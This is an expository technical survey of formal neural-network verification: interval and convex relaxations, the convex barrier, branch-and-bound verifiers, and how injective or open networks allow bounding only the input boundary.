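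Each version of the theorem covers activations that the other does not. The identity works only in floating point, while, for example, a function that is constant over the whole range of floating-point numbers and rises only beyond it works only over the reals. Because of rounding, programs that consist only of floating-point additions, multiplications and constants, without loops or branches, can also reproduce every floating-point program that halts, takes finite inputs and returns finite or infinite numbers. Interval analysis of these programs gives the exact smallest and largest outputs on every box.

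The networks in the proof are again enormous, because the construction builds the indicator of a set by adding up the indicators of all the boxes inside it. Even for one 32-bit input between −1 and 1, there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ intervals with floating-point endpoints.

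## What tighter relaxations than boxes can and cannot repair

Box analysis gives |x| an upper bound of 2 on [−1, 1] because it treats the outputs of two ReLUs, a and b, as unrelated. Tighter analyses keep some of the relations between neurons as linear inequalities. The inequality a + b ≤ 1 excludes the pair a = 1, b = 1, which the separate intervals [0, 1] allow. A relaxation is a set of constraints that every achievable combination of values satisfies, so bounds computed from it are sound. Verifiers mostly use convex relaxations, in which every point on the line segment between two permitted points is also permitted. When the constraints are linear, linear programming can efficiently find the smallest and largest permitted outputs.

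### The triangle relaxation

Affine layers need no relaxation, because y = Wx + b is already a linear constraint. Stable ReLUs need none either, since they output 0 or return their input. Only unstable ReLUs cause a loss. If the input v of a ReLU lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation replaces y = ReLU(v) with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ v

y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation of this neuron alone can be tighter.

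For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], call the two outputs a and b. Their upper bounds are

a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The upper bounds on a and b add up to 1 for every x, so the output is at most 1. Since neither a nor b is negative, the output interval is [0, 1], which is exact. As x increases, one upper bound rises as fast as the other falls, and box analysis ignores this relation.

The same holds on any interval [l, u] around zero. The two upper bounds add up to a line that equals |l| at l and u at u, so its maximum is the larger of |l| and u, which is also the maximum of |x|. The triangle relaxation is therefore precise for this network even though |x| maps −1 and 1 to the same output, whereas no network for |x| is precise under box analysis.

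In the running example, on B = [0, 2] × [0, 1], the first neuron is stable, so a₁ = x₁ + x₂. The second has an input between −1 and 2, so a₂ ≤ 2(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3. Therefore

f(x) ≥ (x₁ + 5x₂ − 2)/3,

which is lowest at (0, 0), where it equals −2/3. For the upper bound, a₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ gives f(x) ≤ 2x₂ ≤ 2. The result is [−2/3, 2], compared with [−2, 3] for boxes and a true range of [0, 2].

The triangle relaxation gives the same interval for the other encoding, ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), although the two encodings have different box bounds. Their unstable neurons differ only by a linear term, because ReLU(v) = v + ReLU(−v), and the relaxation is exact on linear terms.

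### DeepPoly and CROWN

The triangle relaxation takes a lot of computation in deep networks. It gives each unstable neuron two lower bounds, and Baader and colleagues note that the number of constraints on a later neuron can grow exponentially with depth when the analysis expresses them all in terms of the inputs. Solving one linear program per neuron avoids this growth but is still slow for large networks.

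DeepPoly and CROWN, which are mathematically identical, keep the upper line but only one lower line, y ≥ λv, where λ is 0 or 1. With one line on each side, the analysis can work backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight, until only the network's inputs remain. It then finds the extreme value of a linear function on the input box. Newer verifiers allow any λ between 0 and 1 and optimize it separately for each neuron, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes.

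The choice of λ affects how tight the bounds are. In the running example, λ = 1 gives the exact upper bound of 2, while λ = 0 gives 3, no better than boxes. A bad choice can give looser bounds than boxes. For |x| on [−1, 2], suppose the analysis uses a ≥ x for the first ReLU and b ≥ 0 for the second. Each line is the better fit for its own neuron because it leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. But together they give only a + b ≥ x, so the lower bound is −1, whereas box analysis gives the correct value of 0. With λ = 0 for every neuron, DeepPoly is never looser than box analysis.

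### Relaxing several neurons together

Even the triangle relaxation treats neurons in the same layer separately. The 2026 version of Mao and colleagues' paper on multi-neuron relaxations illustrates this with the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which always outputs 0. At x = 0, the triangle on [−1, 1] allows each ReLU to output anything from 0 to 1/2, so one may output 1/2 while the other outputs 0, although both receive the same input. The computed interval is [−1/2, 1/2], half as wide as the box result but still not exact.

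Verification researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. In *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, Roth (2021) attributes it to considering a separate worst case for each neuron. Roth also warns that the errors can grow from layer to layer because later bounds depend on earlier ones.

A multi-neuron relaxation instead encloses the joint values of a group of neurons in a convex set. In the example, both ReLUs give the same output at every x, so their joint convex hull contains only pairs of equal values and the difference is exactly 0. The k-ReLU method (2019) relaxes groups of at most k unstable neurons this way.

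If the group is the whole of the network's only hidden layer, the bounds are always exact. The output is a linear function of that layer, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set as on the set's convex hull, so spurious points in the hull cannot produce an output outside the true range. In a deeper network, the function after the first hidden layer is not linear, and this argument fails.

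### Functions of one input

Baader and colleagues determined which continuous piecewise linear functions of one input have a precise encoding under each relaxation. ReLU networks compute exactly these functions. Such a function is convex if its slope never decreases. In the table, "yes" means that every function in the class has a precise encoding.

| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | All piecewise linear |
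|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly (λ always 0 or always 1) | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

For convex functions, the proof generalizes the calculation for |x|. On an interval, the convex hull of a convex function's graph is the region between the graph and the straight line joining its ends. When we add two convex functions, these lines add too, so the sum of the hulls is the hull of the sum. A convex function with n linear pieces is a linear function plus n − 1 ReLUs with positive weights, one for each corner. The triangle relaxation gives the hull of each ReLU, and adding these gives the hull of the whole function.

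Each of these ReLUs can open to the left or to the right, as long as the linear part compensates, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ such networks encode the same function. The triangle relaxation is precise for all of them, but DeepPoly is much more sensitive to the encoding. For example, |x| also equals −x + 2 ReLU(x). On [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation still gives [0, 1] for this encoding, but DeepPoly with λ = 0 drops the ReLU term from the lower bound, which leaves −x ≥ −1. For DeepPoly with λ = 0, Baader and colleagues prove that only one network of a standard one-layer form is precise for each convex function, the one whose ReLUs all open away from the minimum, as in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

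DeepPoly with λ = 1 can handle the same functions as with λ = 0, but needs different networks. For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], λ = 1 gives the loose lower bound −1. Writing the ReLU as x + ReLU(−x) gives the exact lower bound 0, because the lower line for ReLU(−x) is −x, which cancels the x.

The result for multi-neuron relaxations follows from the argument about linear outputs, because a network with one hidden layer can encode any piecewise linear function of one input.

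The open entries appear to remain unresolved. Mao and colleagues write that single-neuron relaxations limit exactly bounded networks to functions of one input, but they support this only by citing Baader and colleagues, and they do not determine which of those functions can be bounded exactly. For a function that is neither monotone nor convex, an unsuitable encoding certainly fails. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) an upper bound of 4/3 on [−1, 2], though this step function never exceeds 1. The nested encoding of the same step is precise, so the failure of one encoding does not show that every encoding fails.

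### The maximum of two inputs

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation reaches a limit of its own. The usual network for the maximum is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

On the unit square, box analysis adds [0, 1] to [0, 1] and gives an upper bound of 2. The ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation gives

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which is 3/2 at (1, 1). There, the true output of the ReLU is 0, but the triangle allows 1/2, the average of its outputs for the inputs −1 and 1. These two inputs occur only at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the average of those corners is the centre of the square, not (1, 1). The triangle relaxation considers only the difference x₁ − x₂, which is 0 at both places.

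A relaxation that relates the ReLU to x₂ as well can use the inequality

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

which holds because x₁ and x₂ are at most 1. The output is then at most 1, which is exact. Mao and colleagues obtain this bound from a relaxation that takes the convex hull of one ReLU's output together with all the inputs to its layer. The k-ReLU method does not achieve it for any k, because the network has only one unstable neuron and the method therefore reduces to the triangle relaxation.

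| Network | Inputs | True maximum | Boxes | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | [−1, 1] | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [0, 1]² | 1 | 2 | 3/2 | 1 |

No other encoding of the maximum makes the triangle relaxation precise. Baader and colleagues prove this by zooming in, as in the argument for the running example, until every unstable ReLU switches on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. They then simplify the network layer by layer. With z = x₁ − x₂, any sum of ReLUs applied to multiples of z equals

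γz + α ReLU(z)

for some numbers γ and α. A ReLU applied to an expression of this form that switches only at z = 0 has the same form again. Both replacements keep the triangle bounds at least as tight, because a function with a single corner is convex or concave, and the simplified expression gives its exact hull.

Repeating these steps leaves one hidden layer with a single ReLU of x₁ − x₂, and the only such network that computes the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On a small square with side s and two opposite corners on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the triangle relaxation gives this network an upper bound that is s/2 too high. The bound for the original network is at least as loose on that square, whatever the network's depth. Box analysis of the simplified network gives an upper bound that is s too high, so the triangle relaxation only halves the error.

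The proof makes no use of the fact that the maximum sends different inputs to the same output. The obstacle is a crease that runs diagonally through two inputs, and an injective function can contain the same crease. For example, the map

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ − x₂, max(x₁, x₂))

is injective, since the difference and the maximum determine both inputs. Its second output is still the maximum, so the triangle relaxation is imprecise for every encoding of this map too.

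### The universal convex barrier

Mao and colleagues asked whether multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds for all networks, given unlimited computation. They proved that even the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation can have an arbitrarily large error. For each layer, this relaxation takes the convex set of inputs computed so far and returns the convex hull of all the corresponding input-output pairs.

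Their example has inputs in the square [−1, 1]² and a first layer with two neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

Before the ReLUs, the square becomes a parallelogram. The ReLUs leave the part with two positive coordinates unchanged and move the rest onto the axes or to the origin. The result is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). On the triangle, the network outputs 2 − u₁ − u₂, which has a minimum of 1. On each segment, one coordinate is 0 and contributes 1 to the output, so the output is at least 1 there too. The true minimum is therefore 1.

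The ends of the arms come from the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). No input produces the midpoint of the two ends, (1, 1), but every convex set that contains both ends contains it too. At (1, 1), the rest of the network outputs 0. The later constraints cannot exclude this point, because they must be sound for the whole convex set that the first layer passes on. The computed lower bound is therefore at most 0. Scaling up the output weights scales up the error by the same factor.

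Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem in general. Suppose an analysis may take the exact hull of any block of consecutive layers up to 99% of the network's depth. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass values on unchanged between the folding layer and the layers that compute the absolute values, until no block can include both. The convex hull taken between them then causes the same error. This works for any fixed fraction below 100%, so they rename the single-neuron barrier the universal convex barrier.

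### Collapse and non-convexity

In the folded square, the first layer maps the whole region where both ReLUs are inactive to the origin and flattens other regions into the arms. This many-to-one mapping matters only because it makes the set of reachable values non-convex.

The network for the maximum collapses some inputs, but its hidden layer still maps the unit square to a convex set. The hidden layer consists of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a copy of x₂, so it sends all inputs with x₁ < x₂ and the same x₂ to the same point. The image of the unit square is the full triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the convex hull therefore adds nothing, and the bound is exact.

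The reverse case appears in the general proof by Mao and colleagues, which uses the layer

x → (x + 1, ReLU(x))

on [−1, 1]. This layer is injective, because its first output determines x. Its image is a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the convex hull adds the point (1, 1/2). If the later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1/2|, the true minimum is 1/2, but the computed lower bound is 0 because of this added point. So non-convexity is enough to cause the error, even where the layer collapses nothing.

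The function computed by the whole network need not collapse anything either. After the same first layer, let the network compute

u₁ − 1 − 10 ReLU(u₂ − ReLU(u₁ − 1)).

On the bent line, u₂ always equals ReLU(u₁ − 1), so the correction is 0 and the network returns x. At the spurious point (1, 1/2), the correction is 5, so the computed lower bound is −5 or lower, while the true minimum on [−1, 1] is −1. Every hidden layer can keep u₁ = x + 1, so that no layer merges two inputs. A poor encoding of the identity can therefore make the bounds from every layer-by-layer convex relaxation loose, even without any merging.

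Mao and colleagues also extend the barrier to sigmoid and tanh, which never map two different numbers to the same value. A layer with such activations can map a square to a non-convex set without merging any points.

### Carrying the input through the network

Mao and colleagues propose two ways to make multi-neuron bounds exact. One is to change how the network encodes its function. They prove (Theorem 5.1) that for any network f and any convex polytope X of inputs, there is a network g that equals f on X and has exact bounds on X under the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation.

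The construction in the appendix keeps all the neurons of f and adds one neuron per input to every hidden layer. Each new neuron carries a copy of its input. If the input xᵢ is never below lᵢ on X, then

ReLU(xᵢ − lᵢ) + lᵢ = xᵢ,

so the copy passes through each ReLU unchanged. Mao and colleagues explain the idea in terms of information, arguing that the copies bring enough information about the input to the last layer for exact bounds. They do not mention injectivity, but the copies do make every hidden layer an injective function of the input.

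However, this construction does not repair the folded square. With copies, the first hidden layer holds both u and x. At the ends of the two arms, these values are

- u = (2, 0) with x = (−1, −1);
- u = (0, 2) with x = (−1, 1).

Their midpoint, with u = (1, 1) and x = (−1, 0), still lies in the convex hull. The true value of u at (−1, 0) is (1/2, 1/2), so the copy of x would be enough to show the midpoint is spurious. But the later layers compute the output from u alone, so the lower bound is still at most 0.

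The printed proof assumes that the set computed for the last hidden layer is the hull of the values that actually occur there. This holds with one hidden layer but can fail in deeper networks. It also contradicts a lemma in the same paper, under which the relaxation can do no better than cutting the network at any hidden layer and taking the convex hull there.

The theorem itself is true for a simpler reason. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of a one-output network f on X. Then

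g(x) = M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f(x) − m))

equals f on X, and its computed bounds cannot leave [m, M]. This is the same trick as in the deeper network for |x|, which cuts off the impossible values above 1. It works even with box analysis, and a network with several outputs can treat each one separately.

This version has little practical use because constructing g requires knowing m and M, the numbers a verifier is trying to find. The bounds may also be loose on smaller input sets inside X. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly give a practical algorithm. They contrast it with the impossibility result for max under the triangle relaxation, but that result is about a single network having exact bounds on every box. For the unit square alone, the same construction gives a network for max that even box analysis bounds exactly.

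### Splitting the input set

The other repair is to split the input set without changing the network. For |x| on [−1, 1], splitting at 0 makes box analysis exact, because on each half one of the two ReLUs always outputs 0.

For the usual max network, a verifier cannot prove the exact upper bound of 1 by dividing the unit square into finitely many boxes. Any such division includes a box [p, 1] × [q, 1], with p and q below 1. On this box, x₁ − x₂ can be as large as 1 − q, so the computed upper bound is 2 − q, which is greater than 1. With n² equal squares, the upper bound is 1 + 1/n, so an 11 by 11 grid is enough to prove that the output stays below 1.1.

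A single cut along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ lets methods that treat affine layers exactly prove an upper bound of 1. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU returns its input, so the network's output is x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) = x₁. On the other side, the output is x₂, and both outputs are at most 1. Box analysis still gets an upper bound of 2 where x₁ ≥ x₂, because it adds the intervals for x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as if they were unrelated.

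The folded square needs three pieces: one where the first neuron is inactive, one where the second is inactive, and one where both are active. The first layer maps each piece to a convex set, either an arm with its continuation to the origin or the triangle. Every piece then gets a lower bound of 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact whenever each piece of the input set stays a convex polytope throughout the network. Finitely many such pieces are enough for any ReLU network, since the network is affine on each of finitely many polyhedra.

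### Branch and bound

Modern complete verifiers choose these pieces by branch and bound. They first bound the output with a fast relaxation, usually a version of CROWN. If the bound does not prove the property, they split the problem on an unstable neuron, whose input is at least 0 in one subproblem and at most 0 in the other. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so it no longer contributes relaxation error. The verifiers discard the subproblems they can now prove and split the rest further. Once no unstable neurons remain, the network is affine on each piece and linear programming gives exact bounds. Branch and bound can therefore verify a network exactly despite the convex barrier, but the number of subproblems can double with each neuron split.

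The order of the splits can change the number of subproblems from exponential to linear. A network can compute the maximum of d numbers with d − 1 unstable ReLUs by comparing x₁ with x₂, then the larger of these with x₃, and so on. Mao and colleagues count 2ᵈ⁻¹ subproblems for exact bounds on this network with single-neuron relaxations, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, while their multi-neuron relaxation needs no splits. The count of 2ᵈ⁻¹ is right if the verifier splits on the first comparison first, because every later comparison then remains unresolved in both branches. But if it starts with the last comparison, one branch has output x_d and needs no more splits, while the other is the same problem with one input fewer. Continuing this way takes only d subproblems, or 20 for 20 inputs.

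Much recent work therefore tries to choose splits better or to learn more from each one. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international competition VNN-COMP in both 2024 and 2025, uses two such techniques. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, reuse the results of solved subproblems. Suppose the verifier has proved the property whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any remaining violation must then have at least one of them active. With an indicator z that is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this becomes

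z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1,

and the verifier can add this inequality to every other subproblem. It relates two neurons that the triangle relaxation would treat separately. They can also belong to different layers, which a layer-by-layer relaxation would never consider together.

After a split, the allowed inputs no longer fill the original box, so the bounds on all other neurons could be tighter too. Recomputing them in full is usually too slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) instead uses the linear constraints from the splits to cut away parts of the input box, then re-evaluates stored linear bounds on the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, versus 10 for full recomputation. In some cases, the method reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

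Because ReLU is convex, some neurons need no split. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) writes ReLU(v) as (v + |v|)/2 and considers the last hidden layer when the verifier seeks a lower bound on the output. If a ReLU has a positive output weight, only its lower side matters. The constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v describe that side exactly, so the minimum is correct without a split. Only neurons with negative output weights need one, and the reverse holds for an upper bound. This is why the triangle relaxation found the exact upper bound but not the exact lower bound in the running example, where the unstable neuron has weight −1.

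Xu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, a single calculation covering the whole network cannot achieve a similar saving in earlier layers. Their verifier therefore treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last, and uses the tighter bounds to make later neurons stable before it reaches them. On their benchmarks, it reduced the timeout rate by up to 40% compared with β-CROWN, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier.

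Mao and colleagues recommend multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound because tighter bounds can resolve a subproblem before it needs another split. However, each bound takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes using a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons, computing joint bounds only for these, and relaxing the rest one at a time.

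## When layers are injective and what that gains

A verifier can use tighter relaxations or branch and bound on any ReLU network. If the network is injective and has as many outputs as inputs, the verifier can also save computation by enclosing only the outputs from the boundary of the input set. The usual way to get an injective network is to make every layer injective.

### Strictly increasing activations

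Adding biases never makes two different vectors equal, and neither does applying a strictly increasing activation such as tanh or leaky ReLU. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) points out that a layer with such an activation is therefore injective whenever multiplication by its weight matrix is. For n inputs, this requires the matrix to have n linearly independent rows.

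An injective activation does not make the bounds tight, however. Let L be the leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 for negative numbers. The layer x → (L(x), L(−x)) is injective, and its two outputs add up to 0.99|x|. On [−1, 1], box analysis bounds this sum by [−0.02, 2], but the true range is [0, 0.99].

Such a layer can also nearly merge inputs, since L maps two negative values that differ by 1 to values 0.01 apart. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, suggest that for leaky ReLU the more interesting question is how much a layer can shrink the distance between two inputs.

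### The criterion for ReLU layers

Take a ReLU layer with n inputs and no biases, whose neurons compute ReLU(wᵢ · x). Puthawala and colleagues prove that the layer is injective on the whole input space exactly when, for every input x,

the rows wᵢ with wᵢ · x ≥ 0 span the input space.

They call such a set of rows a directed spanning set. Rows span the space if no nonzero direction is perpendicular to all of them.

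If the rows fail to span at some x, some direction is perpendicular to all of them. A small step in that direction leaves their neurons unchanged. The remaining neurons have strictly negative inputs at x, so they still output 0 after the step. The layer therefore gives the same output before and after the step.

For the converse, suppose x and y give the same output. A neuron with a positive input at x has the same input at y. Any other neuron has an input of at most 0 at both points, so its input at their midpoint can be nonnegative only if it is 0 at both. Every neuron with a nonnegative input at the midpoint therefore has the same input at x and y. The weight rows of these neurons span the space, so x = y.

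The criterion implies a minimum width of 2n. At an input x where no nonzero row gives exactly 0, the rows that are positive must span the space, so there are at least n of them. The rows that are negative at x are positive at −x, so there must be at least n of those too. A layer with exactly 2n neurons is injective only if its rows form n linearly independent vectors, each paired with a negative multiple of itself.

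For two inputs, the smallest injective layers have four neurons, but not every layer with four neurons is injective:

| Neurons | Injective on the plane? |
|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(−x₂) | yes |
| ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | no |

The first layer applies the injective pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) to each input coordinate. The second layer differs from the first in a single weight. At (−1, −1/2), only the second layer's third neuron is active, and that neuron's weight row does not span the plane. The second layer sends both (−1, −1/2) and (−1, −3/4) to (0, 0, 1, 0), so it is not injective.

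The running example's hidden layer has only two neurons, so it cannot be injective on the plane. It is not injective on B = [0, 2] × [0, 1] either, since it maps both (0, 1) and (1/4, 3/4) to (1, 0).

On a bounded input set, a layer with biases can be injective with only n neurons, by copying each input as ReLU(xᵢ − lᵢ), where lᵢ is the input's lower bound. In *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) prove that a layer is injective on a convex set if, at every point of the set, the weight rows of the neurons with nonnegative inputs span the input space. Each neuron's input includes its bias, so raising a bias can only help satisfy this condition.

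Puthawala and colleagues reduce the case with biases to the case without them by discarding every neuron with a negative bias. This is too strict, since it rejects some injective layers. For example, the layer (ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(2 − x)) is injective because its first output determines x when x is above 1 and its second determines x otherwise. But the reduction discards the first neuron, which has a negative bias, and the layer is not injective without it.

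A network can also be injective even if one of its layers is not injective on its whole input space. For example, a layer that applies ReLU to each input maps all negative values to zero, but it never receives negative values if it follows another ReLU layer.

### How wide a random layer has to be

A layer with random weights needs to be much wider than 2n to be injective. With 2n neurons, an input activates about n of them on average, but the criterion has to hold for every input, including the one that activates the fewest.

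Suppose all weights are independent draws from a normal distribution and there are no biases. Maillard and colleagues use a theorem of Thomas Cover to show that a layer needs at least 3n neurons to be injective when n is large. With fewer than 2n random rows, some input almost certainly makes all their outputs negative. If the layer has fewer than 3n rows, some input therefore switches off nearly 2n of them and leaves fewer than n active, too few to span the input space.

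Puthawala and colleagues placed the threshold between 3.3n and 10.5n. Maillard and colleagues refuted a later heuristic prediction of about 8.34n and, using methods from the physics of disordered materials, predicted about 6.7n. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved the formula behind this prediction. As n grows, the probability that the layer is injective tends to 0 below the threshold and to 1 above it. The proof places the threshold between 4n and 7n, and evaluating the formula numerically gives about 6.698n. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 670 neurons, compared with 200 in a layer built from opposite pairs.

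### How hard injectivity is to check

Froese and colleagues proved in 2024 that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The problem remains coNP-complete even if the layer has no biases and each neuron uses at most two inputs.

The proof builds a layer from a graph of nodes joined by arrows. Each node i has a number xᵢ, which is fixed at 0 for one node. An arrow from i to j becomes the neuron ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which is active when the arrow points to the larger number. An active neuron gives the difference between two numbers, so the active neurons determine all the numbers only if their arrows connect all the nodes. The layer is injective exactly when the active neurons' arrows connect all the nodes for every possible ordering of the numbers, and it is hard to decide whether they do.

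For layers with few inputs, the same paper gives a faster algorithm. It searches for an input at which the active rows fail to span the space. If the layer has d inputs, each step finds at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active, and tries each in turn. Every choice adds an independent row, so there are at most d steps. The running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the layer. The first factor is 64 for three inputs and about 26 billion for ten.

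Froese and colleagues (2025) show that this advantage is limited to shallow networks. With two or more hidden layers, a standard assumption rules out any algorithm whose exponential part depends only on the number of inputs.

Building injectivity into a layer is easier than testing for it. A layer that contains an opposite pair for each row of an invertible matrix is injective, whatever its other neurons compute.

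### Enclosing only the boundary

Set-boundary analysis, which Liang and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2022, uses injectivity to reduce the set a verifier must enclose. Suppose a network f has as many outputs as inputs and is injective on a box B. Then f is a homeomorphism from B to f(B), meaning a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. Because B and f(B) lie in spaces of the same dimension, f maps interior points to interior points and boundary points to boundary points, so the boundary of f(B) consists of the outputs from the boundary of B.

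This is enough to verify that every output lies in a convex safe set S. Suppose S contains every output from the boundary of B. Take any other output y and draw a straight line through it. Since f(B) is bounded, the line leaves f(B) in both directions, each time at a boundary point of f(B). Both points are in S, so by convexity S also contains the segment between them, which includes y.

Liang and colleagues require only that S is simply connected, meaning that every loop in S can shrink to a point without leaving S. This is not enough in three or more dimensions. For example, the shell of a hollow ball is simply connected and contains the boundary of the solid ball, but not its centre. Convex sets such as boxes avoid this problem.

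The two linear layers that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and then recover the inputs show what the method saves. On [−1, 1]², box analysis gives x₁ an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. If we divide each side of the square into k equal parts, we can analyse either

- all k² small squares, which gives an upper bound of 1 + 1/k;
- only the 4k segments on the boundary, which gives the same bound.

An upper bound of 1.01 therefore takes 10,000 squares but only 400 segments. Liang and colleagues needed the same numbers for their invertible network with five hidden tanh neurons, dividing either the whole input square into 10,000 pieces or only its boundary into 400. Even undivided, the boundary gave a smaller enclosure than the whole square, though not small enough for the proof. Each edge has one fixed coordinate, which leaves less for the wrapping effect to enlarge.

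If the verifier divides each of d inputs into k intervals, the full input region contains kᵈ boxes and its boundary contains 2d · kᵈ⁻¹ pieces. The boundary has fewer pieces only if k is greater than 2d, so checking only the boundary reduces the work most when there are few inputs and the verifier has to divide them finely.

When a network has one input, the boundary of the input interval is just two points. If the network is injective, running it on those two points gives its exact range, no matter how loose the bounds from box analysis are. This works even for 2x − x, whose box bounds are three times as wide as its true range.

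### When the interior reaches the edge

Without injectivity, skipping the interior of the input set can make the analysis unsound. The function 1 − |x| equals 0 at both ends of [−1, 1] but reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 0. A verifier that checks only the endpoints would find that the output is always 0, and could then wrongly certify that it never exceeds 1/2. Box analysis of the whole interval is imprecise but sound.

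The same error can occur with an injective layer that has more outputs than inputs. The layer x → (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) maps the interval [−1, 1] to a bent line in the plane. The line has no interior in the plane, so all of its points are boundary points, including the corner at (0, 0), which is the image of the interior point x = 0. If the next layer adds the two outputs, the result is |x|, which takes every value from 0 to 1 on the interval, but the endpoints give only the value 1.

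A ReLU layer that is injective on the whole space has at least twice as many outputs as inputs, so a verifier cannot apply the boundary argument to that layer alone. It can still apply the argument to a sequence of layers that is injective as a whole and has as many outputs as inputs.

If a network folds only part of the input set, Liang and colleagues skip an interior region where it does not fold and enclose everything else. To find this region, they divide the input set into small squares and use interval arithmetic to check whether the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is nonzero throughout each square. In a non-injective network with two inputs, seven tanh neurons and two outputs, 31,473 of 40,000 squares passed. That left 9,071 to enclose, including some that had passed but touched the boundary of the input set. The test requires the network to be differentiable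 everywhere, so it does not work for ReLU networks.

Liang and colleagues treat a nonzero determinant as proof of injectivity, but it only guarantees that the network is injective near each point, so two distant inputs can still have the same output. The method is still sound because the boundary argument does not depend on injectivity.

### Open maps

The argument needs f to be an open map, one that sends every open set to an open set. Any interior point x of B lies in an open set U inside B. If f is open, f(U) is an open set inside f(B) that contains f(x), so f(x) is an interior point of f(B). Therefore, only boundary inputs can map to the boundary of the output set. Some boundary inputs may also map to the interior, but this only adds unnecessary work.

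The sum x₁ + x₂ is open but not injective. On the unit square, it reaches its minimum only at one corner and its maximum only at the opposite corner, so its values on the boundary give the correct range.

*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network is an open map if its layers never get wider, its weight matrices have full rank and its activations are continuous and strictly monotone. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU meet the activation condition, but plain ReLU does not, because it sends the open interval (−2, −1) to the single point 0.

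In one experiment, they compared the method with box analysis on a sigmoid network with two inputs, hidden layers of four and three neurons, and two outputs. The first layer increases the dimension from two to four, so they used ordinary box analysis there. The remaining layers form an open map, so they then enclosed only the eight faces of the resulting four-dimensional box. On the input box [−0.5, 0.5]², the results were:

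| Output | Box analysis | With boundary analysis | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | [0.8952, 1.2753] | [0.9040, 1.2640] | 5.3% |
| Second | [−0.2896, 0.2783] | [−0.2656, 0.2449] | 10.1% |

On two other small networks, the average reduction compared with box analysis was between 6% and 11%, depending on the network and the size of the input box. Combining the method with DeepZ, which encloses sets in zonotopes (symmetric polytopes that keep some linear relations between neurons), reduced the average output width by 2% to 23% across six networks. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, and its summary gives larger ones. All these networks had random weights, so the experiments do not show how much the method would help on trained networks.

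### Classifiers and neural ODEs

Image classifiers are poorly suited to boundary analysis. An MNIST handwritten-digit classifier has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so it cannot be a homeomorphism. It can still be an open map, but its input box has 1,568 faces, and each face fixes only one pixel, so enclosing a face is almost the same problem as enclosing the whole box.

Openness also limits what a network can compute. An open network with one output cannot have a maximum or minimum in the interior of any input set, so it cannot compute 1 − |x| or give a positive score to a region completely surrounded by inputs with negative scores. No such network can correctly classify all three points in the three-point problem, where the middle point has a different label from its neighbours.

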